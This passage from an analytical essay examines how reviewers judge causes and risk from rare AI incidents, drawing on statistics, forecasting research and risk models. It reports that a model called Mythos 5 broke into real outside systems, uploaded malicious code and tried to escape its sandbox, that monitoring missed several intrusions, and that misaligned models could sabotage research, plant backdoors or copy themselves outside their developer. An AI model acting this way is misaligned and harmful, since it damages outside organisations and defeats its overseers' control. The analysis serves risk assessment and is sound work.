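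Anthropic's July and September accounts also conflict factually. In July the company wrote that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. If so, correcting the belief should have prevented the attack. Anthropic tested this by editing the Mythos 5 transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to uploading malicious code, then letting it continue from there many times. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs.

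This is strong evidence against the July explanation, though part of it still holds. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the code by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The operator's instructions and the model's tendencies therefore both mattered. These reruns started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and Anthropic cautions that edited transcripts can produce unrepresentative behaviour. The reruns are still better evidence than another reading of the original log, because they could have supported the July explanation.

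The choice of explanation affects what a threat model predicts. An analyst who blamed an incident only on the test environment would expect little trouble from the same model in other kinds of tasks. But when Anthropic simulated ordinary programming and data work, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 made no such attempts, which is hard to explain by the environment alone.

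### Fixing the choices in advance

The most direct remedy is to make the choices before the data arrive. A review team could write down what will count as an incident, how far back each investigation will go, which categories of cause it will use and whether one incident can have several causes. When the next incident occurs, the team would apply that scheme first and report any new ideas separately.

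Gelman and Loken describe an exploratory study in which the psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues found a large, significant relationship between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, Nosek's team repeated the experiment on a large new sample with a preregistered analysis. If the first estimate had been correct, the second study would have had a 99% chance of a significant result, but its result was not significant (p = 0.59).

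Gelman and Loken don't think preregistration can be a general solution, because they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses beforehand and nobody can collect additional wars or financial crises to test a theory on. But a developer that keeps the model and the logs can rerun the situation that led to an AI incident. A reviewer could look for a cause in half of the reruns and test it on the other half, although the result might still apply only to that incident. A list of causes fixed in advance can also be out of date. A team that wrote its list in 2024 might not have included agents leaving instructions for one another on a message board.

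Blind coding addresses a different weakness, which is that knowing how a run ended changes how a reviewer interprets everything before it. Several people independently code each log without knowing the ending, which company was involved or what the others decided. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5, showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Human reviewers who have already settled on an explanation may be prone to the same error.

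Reviewers should also report how far the coders agreed beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people code the 52 incidents in Ng and colleagues' survey, each marks 40 as preventable, and they agree on 44, or 85%. Two people who handed out the same number of labels at random would agree on about 64%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

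(0.846 − 0.645) ÷ (1 − 0.645) = 0.57

A kappa of 0.57 means the coders achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance agreement, which is less reassuring than the raw agreement rate of 85%. Even a kappa of one wouldn't show that they were right, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. This is especially concerning when the coders are copies of one AI model. It is also difficult to blind coders to the outcome of an incident that has been in the news for months.

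Some choices have no single right answer, and for these a reviewer can use multiverse analysis, which means carrying out the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. Gelman and Loken recommend something close to this when replication isn't possible, namely analysing all the relevant comparisons instead of only the significant ones. For example, a reviewer might ask what share of the six serious incidents of 2026 came from a problem with the test environment:

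| What the reviewer counts | Someone misconfigured the environment | The environment had an unintended way out | A perfectly sealed environment would have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents (6) | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Organisations (3) | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Agents (about 717) | 1% | 99% | 100% |

The answer ranges from 1% to 100%, even though no one disputes what happened. The first column includes only Anthropic's incidents, and the second adds OpenAI's. The third is 100% almost by definition, because an agent that can't reach an outside system can't attack one. This column is also the closest to the question Ng and colleagues asked, which may help explain why their figure was so high.

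A reader shouldn't treat the nine results as equally good or average them. Counting agents is hard to defend here, because about 700 of them took part in one intrusion. Without the row that counts agents, the lowest figure rises to 33%. But leaving out a row is also a choice, and a reviewer who makes it after seeing the table has the original problem again. The table also can't include a cause that nobody has thought to code. A reviewer who drew up the table in August would have had no column for the training exercises that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5, because the company didn't disclose that decision until September.

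## Statistical rules compared with expert judgement

A review team that settles its categories before an incident already uses a rule for part of its judgement. It could go further and use a formula to decide which agents or jobs are most dangerous. This would be actuarial prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the same inputs in the same way each time. The usual alternative is for an expert to look at the whole case and give an opinion. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1940s, and rules have usually done at least as well as experts. But most of those rules came from large numbers of cases with known outcomes, so the findings may not hold for a company with four incidents.

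### What Meehl compared

Paul Meehl, who co-wrote the 1955 paper on warning signs for rare conditions, published a short book called *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. He separated collecting information from combining it. A psychologist's impression from an interview can go into a formula, and a psychologist can look at a test score, so the dispute was about whether the psychologist or the formula combines the information better. An online notebook, *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), describes a typical study design. Researchers ask doctors which features of a heart trace they look at, fit a formula to those features, and compare its diagnoses with the doctors'.

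*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from the book, describes a study in which the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions with those of an equation. Both predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. The equation used only rank at school and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both numbers, and also interviewed the students and read their files. For men, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual grades, compared with 0.35 for the counsellors' (zero means no linear relationship and one means a perfect one). For women, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.69. The extra information didn't make the counsellors more accurate than the equation.

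Meehl found about 20 comparisons of statistical prediction with expert judgement, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Two later meta-analyses of many more studies found a modest average advantage for the statistical method and many ties. Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) covered human health and behaviour. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered predictions by mental health practitioners and based their main result on the 48 comparisons that met their strictest criteria.

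| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average gain in accuracy from rules | Rule clearly better | Expert clearly better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | about 10% | 33–47% of studies | 6–16% of studies |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 67 | 13% | about half of comparisons | about a tenth of comparisons |

Supporters and critics of rules can both cite these figures. A rule was rarely much worse than an expert, which is a good argument for using one if it is also cheaper. But in more than half of the studies that Grove and colleagues examined, the rule wasn't much better either.

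The advantage may be smaller still in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* covered 31 studies with 46 comparisons and found that the rules were rarely better than doctors' own judgement. This may be partly because doctors often find out within days whether a diagnosis was right.

### Why rules usually win, and the broken leg

An expert who reads the same file twice may reach different conclusions, depending on how tired they are or what the previous case was like, whereas a formula gives the same answer both times. Experts also have to guess how much each piece of information should count. A fitted formula takes its weights from outcomes, so a vivid detail gets a large weight only if it predicted outcomes in the data.

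Many experts also get poor feedback. A parole interviewer may never hear what became of the people who went free, and can't find out what the others would have done. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where none of the interviewers' ratings correlated above 0.06 with parolees' behaviour over the next year. A formula using the type of offence, past convictions and breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still weak enough that an official who relied on it would often be wrong. People who review AI incidents have a similar problem, because they get feedback only on the incidents that someone notices.

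Meehl allowed one exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind it and their effect on cinema visits is obvious.

Experts tend to see too many cases as exceptions that justify overruling a formula. Suppose a formula makes yes/no predictions and is right 80% of the time. An expert who reverses some of them improves the results only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the reversed cases. Its overall error rate is 20%, so the expert has to pick out cases where it fails more than two and a half times as often as usual. Professionals who assess convicted offenders can often overrule a risk score, and *Betting Against the Odds* calls this power important but largely understudied.

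AI systems change quickly, so reviewers probably encounter more facts that justify overruling a formula than parole boards do. If a company built its formula on agents that worked alone, and the new agent can ask a colleague to fetch a file, an engineer has good reason to overrule a low score. A feeling that the new agent seems more careful is a much worse reason. The company could require reviewers to record each override and the fact behind it, and later count how many were right.

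### Rules with nothing to fit

With four incidents, an analyst can't estimate the weights that made many of these formulas accurate. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that this may matter less than it seems. An improper model uses weights that aren't fitted to outcomes. In the simplest version, the analyst puts every feature on the same scale, decides which direction counts as worse, and adds them up.

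One of Dawes's examples concerned 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The aim was to predict how highly the faculty would rate them a few years later, using test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college:

| Method | Correlation with later ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Formula imitating the committee's ratings | 0.25 |
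| Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on students left out of the fitting | 0.38 |
| Random weights in the right direction | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The formula that imitated the admissions committee predicted students' outcomes better than the committee did, presumably because it applied the committee's preferences more consistently. Formulas with random weights did better still, and equal weights predicted better than weights fitted to the outcomes. The committee had admitted only students it liked, which left less variation to predict, so the correlations are probably all lower than they would be among all applicants.

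Equal weights can predict better than fitted weights because they are not estimated from data, so they do not pick up noise from a small sample. Suppose five uncorrelated features influence a numerical outcome, with true standardised weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Predictions using the true weights would have a correlation of 0.47 with the outcome. Equal weights would give 0.45, even though the largest true weight is three times the smallest. An analyst who fitted the weights by ordinary regression would reach only about 0.30 on new cases with a sample of 20, and about 0.40 with a sample of 50. The analyst would need more than 100 cases to match the accuracy of equal weights.

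But equal weights protect only against errors in the weights. Adding five useless features to the five real ones lowers the correlation from 0.45 to 0.32. Keeping the original five but counting the middle one in the wrong direction lowers it to 0.27. Someone still has to choose the features and their directions, and four incidents are a poor guide to either. An unweighted checklist would also count any feature that the incidents share by chance.

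Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, went further and defended rules that ignore most of the available information. One of these, take-the-best, predicts which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether each city has a top-division football team. If only one does, it picks that city, and otherwise it moves on to the next clue. In their results, averaged over 20 real datasets, regression was the most accurate method on the data used for fitting (77% of pairs, compared with 75% for take-the-best). On new data, regression fell to 68%, while take-the-best got 71% and tallying, which counts the clues on each side, got 69%.

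Those gaps are small, and take-the-best needs enough data to tell which clue is most reliable. Tallying only requires knowing whether each clue points to higher or lower risk, so it better suits a company with four incidents. The company's engineers could list a few conditions that experiments have linked to overstepping, such as a task with no permitted solution, and give each job one point per condition. The total might sort jobs into a sensible order for review, but it would not give the probability that a job with three points goes wrong, which requires outcomes from many such jobs.

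### Whether a score says anything about one person

Psychologists who assess violent offenders have much more data than AI analysts, but still spent years arguing about what a score means for one individual. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) uses 12 items to place a person in one of nine risk categories. Its developers used data on 618 patients released from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. In the seventh category, 55% of the 74 patients committed another violent offence.

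In 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that such scores are "virtually meaningless" for individuals. They used Wilson's formula for a 95% interval, which gives 44% to 66% for the 74 patients. They then set n to one, because they were interested in a single person, and got an interval of 7% to 96%. The resulting intervals for the nine categories overlapped almost completely, which seemed to show that the VRAG couldn't be used to distinguish one person's risk from another's.

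Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that the formula has no meaning with one in place of n. They are right, because n is the number of people observed, which was 74 regardless of whom the estimate is for. A sample of one also couldn't produce a rate of 55%. The error is clear in Hart and colleagues' own example, in which a player wins if a card from an ordinary deck isn't a diamond. They gave the chance of winning a single deal an interval of 12% to 99%. This confuses uncertainty about the outcome with uncertainty about the probability, which is exactly 75% because three-quarters of the cards aren't diamonds.

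*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) makes the same point with jars of pennies. Two sisters bet on whether the next penny from a jar was made at the Denver mint. About 17% of 111 earlier draws from one jar were Denver pennies, so one sister is willing to pay or accept 17 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny is from Denver. She can't know what the next penny will be, but she can still use the earlier draws to estimate what the ticket is worth. The other sister knows that Denver pennies became less common over the years their aunt collected them, and uses that trend to reach a somewhat higher estimate. A statisticians' review, *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), also found the argument of Hart and colleagues seriously mistaken.

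Harris, Rice and Quinsey, developers of the VRAG, defended it with results as well as theory in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (2008). They cited more than 40 evaluations covering about 8,000 people in seven countries, and wrote that observed rates of violence usually didn't differ significantly from expected rates. Hart and colleagues replied in the same exchange of letters that rules had beaten clinicians in slightly less than half of the studies Grove and Meehl reviewed. They also quoted Grove and Meehl as accepting that choosing a reference class for an individual is "a real problem, not a fallacious objection".

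Only their second reply holds up. An estimate of 55% for a new patient assumes that he belongs with the 74, and a narrower interval wouldn't show that he does. The intervals are also wide for small groups. All nine patients in the highest category committed further violence, but the interval for that category runs from 70% to 100%.

Skeem and Monahan (2020), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, think group-based instruments are useful for assessing individuals, and see little evidence that any validated instrument predicts violence better than another. We would expect checklists with similar items to perform about equally if exact weights matter as little as Dawes found.

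An AI developer can use a rate from past runs to guide a decision about the next one. Mossman and Sellke consider it sensible to set a threshold and act on whether the estimate falls above or below it, even when the interval includes the threshold. The developer can therefore use AISI's 21% for another run of Mythos 5 on the same challenge, but not for other models or tasks.

### A checklist for lone attackers

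The VRAG was based on hundreds of cases, but terrorism by people acting alone is far rarer. The best-studied checklist for it is the psychologist J. Reid Meloy's Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes its 18 items, which an assessor marks as present or absent. Eight are warning behaviours that may signal an attack is near, such as planning one or telling a third party about it. The other ten are longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a failed career. Meloy drew the items from existing research and his own casework instead of fitting them to a dataset.

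The TRAP-18 has no cut-off score. It is meant to structure an expert's judgement, which puts it somewhere between a formula and an unaided opinion. One warning behaviour is supposed to be enough for the authorities to manage a case actively, while longer-standing characteristics alone call for monitoring. Guldimann and Meloy report the main samples that researchers have used to test it:

| Sample | People | Comparison |
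| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorists in Europe, 1980–2015 | 22 | None |
| Lone attackers in the US and Europe, 1990–2014 | 111 | 67 completed attacks, 44 thwarted |
| American anti-government extremists, 2004–2014 | 58 | 30 violent, 28 nonviolent |
| North American attackers and people of concern | 56 | 33 attackers, 23 whose risk the authorities managed |

In the first sample, most of the terrorists had 13 of the 18 items. Without a comparison group, this shows only that the items fit people already known to be terrorists, just as a list of shared features fits the four Anthropic incidents. Some researchers have applied the TRAP-18 checklist to a single attacker and found 12, 14 or 15 of the items. In 2026, *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* applied a second version of the checklist to one past attack.

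Comparison groups can mislead too. Planning behaviour was evident in 93% of the thwarted attackers but only 72% of the successful ones. An analyst who fitted weights to this sample would have treated planning as a sign that an attack was less likely. The more likely explanation is that police more often stop people whose plans they can see. A direct threat is one of the eight warning behaviours, but in the sample of 56, attackers were less likely than the others to have made one. Simply adding up the items therefore probably counts direct threats in the wrong direction. The developers say that investigators should always take such threats seriously, but warn against treating their absence as evidence of safety.

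In a sample of 58 extremists, the number of checklist items present correctly classified 76% as violent or nonviolent. Calling everyone violent would have been right for 52%, so the checklist improved on that. But the researchers had chosen a sample that was about half violent. Attackers are so rare among all the people who worry the police that most alarms would be false even with a much better checklist.

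*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) pooled four studies of the TRAP-18's total score, covering 238 people, and found a correlation of 0.62 with violence. The paper gives a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for established tools for predicting reoffending, some of them tested in dozens of studies, and treats the TRAP-18's higher figure as a possible sign of biased samples or overfitting. The individual studies' correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, and the highest came from a study in which only two of 44 people had committed violence.

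In all four studies, the outcome was already known when the researchers scored the cases. Like the Keys to the White House, the checklist has no weights to adjust, but people who know the outcome still have some freedom in deciding which items are present. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found no study that scored people first and then waited to see what they did. They also found none that tested the overall judgement an expert reaches after completing the checklist, which is how the TRAP-18 is meant to be used.

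Checklists may also be less consistent in practice than in research. For the ERG22+, a similar tool used with extremist offenders, two experienced researchers agreed with an average kappa of 0.93 on 50 cases. When 33 trained practitioners scored two cases, their kappas were 0.47 and 0.59. An AI company that wrote a checklist for incident reviewers would need to test whether its own staff agree when using it, because a checklist loses much of the consistency that makes rules useful if reviewers apply it differently.

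Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues still consider such tools useful as lists of things to look at, but say officials should not base important security decisions on them alone. The same seems right for a checklist of AI warning signs.

### How experts and skilled forecasters did on AI

There have been too few AI disasters to test a formula against experts, but researchers can compare people's forecasts of AI progress with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk, also covered nearer-term events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and that 38 questions had been resolved by mid-2025.

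Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on four questions, three of them about scores on standard tests of language models:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
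| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, but they still gave these outcomes only about a one in four chance on average. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single outcome would. Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about every new technology.

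Here too, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A rule that assumes no change will score well on rare disasters until one occurs, so its good score is no evidence that the risk is low. It would also have missed the Olympiad result, because it never predicts change.

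The median forecast was more accurate than the individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. A company that needs a capability forecast could therefore start from the trend, collect several independent opinions, and ask anyone who wants to depart from the trend to name a specific fact that it doesn't account for.

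The tournament doesn't establish whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters about rare harms. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The experts' forecasts of AI progress were more accurate, which is a reason to prefer their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but not necessarily their forecasts of whether a capable system will escape control. Progress was faster than either group expected, which counts against any low risk estimate that rests mainly on slow AI progress. A superforecaster who gave a low estimate because they expected companies to fix problems in time has much less reason to change it.

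Neither group has a track record on rare AI harms, so policymakers shouldn't treat either group's estimate as a measured rate. Experts' explanations of how a harm could happen may be more useful than their percentages, because engineers can test a mechanism within weeks. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who make forecasts about AI roughly every month. If the panel also forecasts near misses and smaller incidents, which happen often enough to score, its results could show whether people who predict capabilities well also predict harm well.

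## How current AI risk assessments fill the gaps between incidents

Developers and regulators have to rate the risk of new AI systems before anyone has a track record of forecasting rare harms, so they combine the few known incidents with other evidence. Some analysts split a harm into steps, estimate a number for each step and multiply the numbers. Others write a structured argument that ends with a verbal rating such as "low". Past incidents influence the calculations most at the start, when analysts choose what to model and set the initial rates, but they influence the written arguments more at the end, when a company decides how far to trust its conclusions.

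### Turning past cyberattacks into a yearly cost

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates a risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the whole chain is to succeed, and how much harm follows. For deliberate attacks, it splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

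The types of attacker, target and method in the methodology paper combine into 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model, so Murray and colleagues first choose among them. They favour scenarios that have been common in the past and drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, but they also include a few novel elements. Past incidents therefore influence which harms are quantified, and an attack unlike any on record will be included only if somebody thinks of it.

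Next, the analysts work backwards from the harm and split the attack into steps small enough for an expert to estimate. Smaller steps also show where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed list of steps will leave out some real routes to the harm, and that an expert judging the attack as a whole might have allowed for these without naming them.

The analysts then estimate a baseline, the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. They rely heavily on historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of errors would catch all three about one time in 20.

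Suppose, for example, that criminal gangs attack mid-sized firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figures here are invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With a capable AI model | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per gang per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times |
| Chance of then spreading unnoticed | 50% | 60% | 1.2 times |
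| Chance of then locking the files | 40% | 50% | 1.25 times |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 times |
| Expected damage per year | $16 million | $81 million | 5.1 times |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage rises fivefold. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts overestimated each of the six factors by 20%, the expected damage would be three times too high.

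The baseline column depends on incidents. If the 20% chance of getting in came from 25 recorded attempts, five of them successful, Wilson's method would give a 95% interval of 9% to 39%. That range alone would put the baseline between $7 million and $31 million a year. The 20% is probably also too high, because a firm may never notice an attack that failed.

### How experts estimate the effect of AI

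AI incidents could in principle supply the other column, but Murray and colleagues judged them too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. They also point out that reports about existing models don't necessarily describe how new ones will behave. They instead use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that analysts can run on any model with few resources.

The analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five for each factor. They then ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a particular task but usually fails at harder ones. The experts estimate how likely a criminal gang with full access to that model would be to develop a certain piece of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They first answer alone, then revise their answers after a group discussion.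 The analysts use the answers to draw a curve from benchmark scores to risk, which they can apply to a model that no criminal has used yet.

The experts also see the base rates, incident reports and similar cases behind the baseline. This gives them something to reason from, but one unusual incident can then influence both columns.

Finally, the analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation. For each expert, a computer draws a value for every factor from the range the expert considered plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the total, provided the scenario is right.

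The cyber report used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine experts took part in the group exercise, which covered only one of the nine scenarios. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. The estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the curve is least certain for the most capable models, which developers most need to assess.

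To cover more scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate the experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated probabilities were close to the human experts' but gave a lower total risk with less uncertainty, especially for highly capable AI. An assessment that relied on them could therefore make the risk look lower and the estimates more precise than one by human experts.

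In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI available at the time than without it. Murray and colleagues don't recommend basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could say where they disagree, which is hard to do when a risk is described only with a word like "significant".

### Experts need incidents too

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what is still unsolved. Malcolm Murray, the lead author on both cyber papers, co-wrote it, so some of the criticism comes from people who use the method.

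Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts think AI will give the attacker either a 20% or a 60% chance of completing each one, with both equally likely. The same estimates give different results depending on whether the uncertainties are independent. If they are, the attack has an average success rate of 6.4%, and there is a one in eight chance that the true rate is 22%. If one underlying ability determines all three, so that the chances are either all 20% or all 60%, the average is 11.2%, and the chance that the true rate is 22% rises to one in two.

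The analysts could add the correlations to the model, but each one is another number to estimate with no better data. Five factors have ten pairs, and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical argument for using few factors.

Expert judgement also can't replace incidents entirely. Jackson and colleagues write that experts struggle "without any prior data to calibrate on". In the 2022 tournament, even experts with years of benchmark results gave only about a one in four chance to the AI outcomes that occurred. Experts estimating how much AI would help a ransomware gang have far fewer outcomes to learn from.

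The baseline will also become harder to update. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, and Jackson and colleagues expect attackers to use AI in less and less obvious ways. Analysts will then have few recent examples of attacks without AI to compare with the rest. They could keep using the old baseline, but defences will have changed since it was set.

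Workshop participants also noted that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk, because analysts model just a few scenarios. A low total therefore doesn't show that a system is safe. The models may be more useful for comparing safeguards. In the ransomware example, halving attackers' chance of getting into the network halves the expected damage, whether a successful attack costs $2.5 million or $10 million. A safeguard that reduces the number of gangs by a tenth would reduce the damage less in either case.

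### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues mostly in prose. One section covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. The section covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, as of July 15.

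*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, summarises the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considers. A model could:

- hold back effort on safety research, or actively sabotage it
- help future misaligned models by planting backdoors in code, or by poisoning their training data
- copy itself to outside computers, or keep running undetected inside the company
- undermine research at other major AI developers, or decisions within major governments.

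None of the six serious incidents of 2026 fits neatly into Anthropic's list of pathways to catastrophe. In most of the incidents, models broke into outside organisations' systems while trying to complete a test. This doesn't refute the list, since none of the incidents was a catastrophe, but it suggests that the pathways came mostly from reasoning about what a misaligned model might do. The list is therefore unlikely to be overfitted to last summer's events, though Anthropic also has few events to check it against.

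Anthropic nevertheless claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the risk from pathways outside the list is low. The post calls the argument for this unsatisfying, and interprets it as saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of pathways and these were the ones it found. This is weak support, because the invented company in the password example could have said the same before one of its agents asked a colleague to fetch a file.

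For the pathways on the list, Anthropic's argument is structured much like the ransomware calculation. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company adds up the risks from three types of misalignment: known problems, unknown severe problems that affect a model's behaviour across many situations (pervasive misalignment), and unknown severe problems that appear only in particular situations. The risk from each type is roughly the probability that the problem exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the probability that the harm goes unstopped.

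However, Anthropic rates the factors in words instead of numbers. For known misalignment, the ratings are high, low and low. If "low" means one in ten, the two low factors together reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but if it means one in 100, they reduce it by a factor of 10,000. Readers can follow why Anthropic gave each rating, but they can't tell how small the total risk is.

### Experience with earlier models

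Anthropic calls unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment in its new models "very unlikely", partly because it found no misalignment of this type in earlier models that went through similar training.

This is a base-rate argument with a small sample. If each new model had a 26% chance of having a problem, ten models in a row would still be free of it 5% of the time. The argument also assumes that the next model belongs in the same reference class as the earlier ones, but Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic concludes only "unlikely" from this argument, which is appropriate for such a small sample, and needs three other arguments to reach "very unlikely".

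The other three arguments concern the company's experiments with deliberately misaligned models, its training process and its alignment tests. Suppose each of the four arguments has a 20% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are wrong is only about 0.16%. But many of Anthropic's claims depend on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight on purpose. A model with this ability might hide the evidence that several of the arguments rely on. If there is a 5% chance of such a model, and it would make all four arguments wrong, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%.

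The LessWrong post describes Anthropic's reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". That reasoning can be sound, but only if the evidence would probably have been found if it existed. When Anthropic searched its logs in the summer, it found four intrusions that nobody at the company had noticed.

Those intrusions also bear on another part of the report, where Anthropic argues that it would probably stop most kinds of harm from its internal use of the models. According to the post's summary, a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, many of the attempts would happen where the company monitors, and staff would probably detect at least one and respond. The four intrusions took place over seven runs. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of being noticed at the time, the chance of missing all seven would have been less than 1%. More likely, the same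 gaps in monitoring hid all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because these runs took place in a partner's test environments, but it shows that repeated attempts make detection more likely only if the monitors don't miss them all for the same reason.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, it called the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its August report raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the increase to the cybersecurity incidents.

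More capable models could also have raised the rating, but a correction from June makes this less likely to be the main reason. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model and its tests, called the alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. On June 25 Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later it chose "low" for Mythos 5 and Model 2, which it considered only slightly more capable overall, so the new evidence probably accounts for most of the difference. The correction also shows that these labels carry little information, since an editing mistake had changed the rating by as much as the summer's incidents did.

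A one-step change in a risk rating, such as from "very low" to "low", doesn't show that the earlier rating was wrong. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious flaw that the tests missed. The risk of catastrophe is 5% with the flaw and 0.01% without it, so the overall risk is about 0.11%, which the assessor rates very low. Incidents then come to light that had a 50% chance of appearing if the flaw exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the flaw rises to 17% and the overall risk to about 0.9%, which the assessor rates low. Both ratings were reasonable when the assessor made them, and the assessor was right to change the first one after the incidents.

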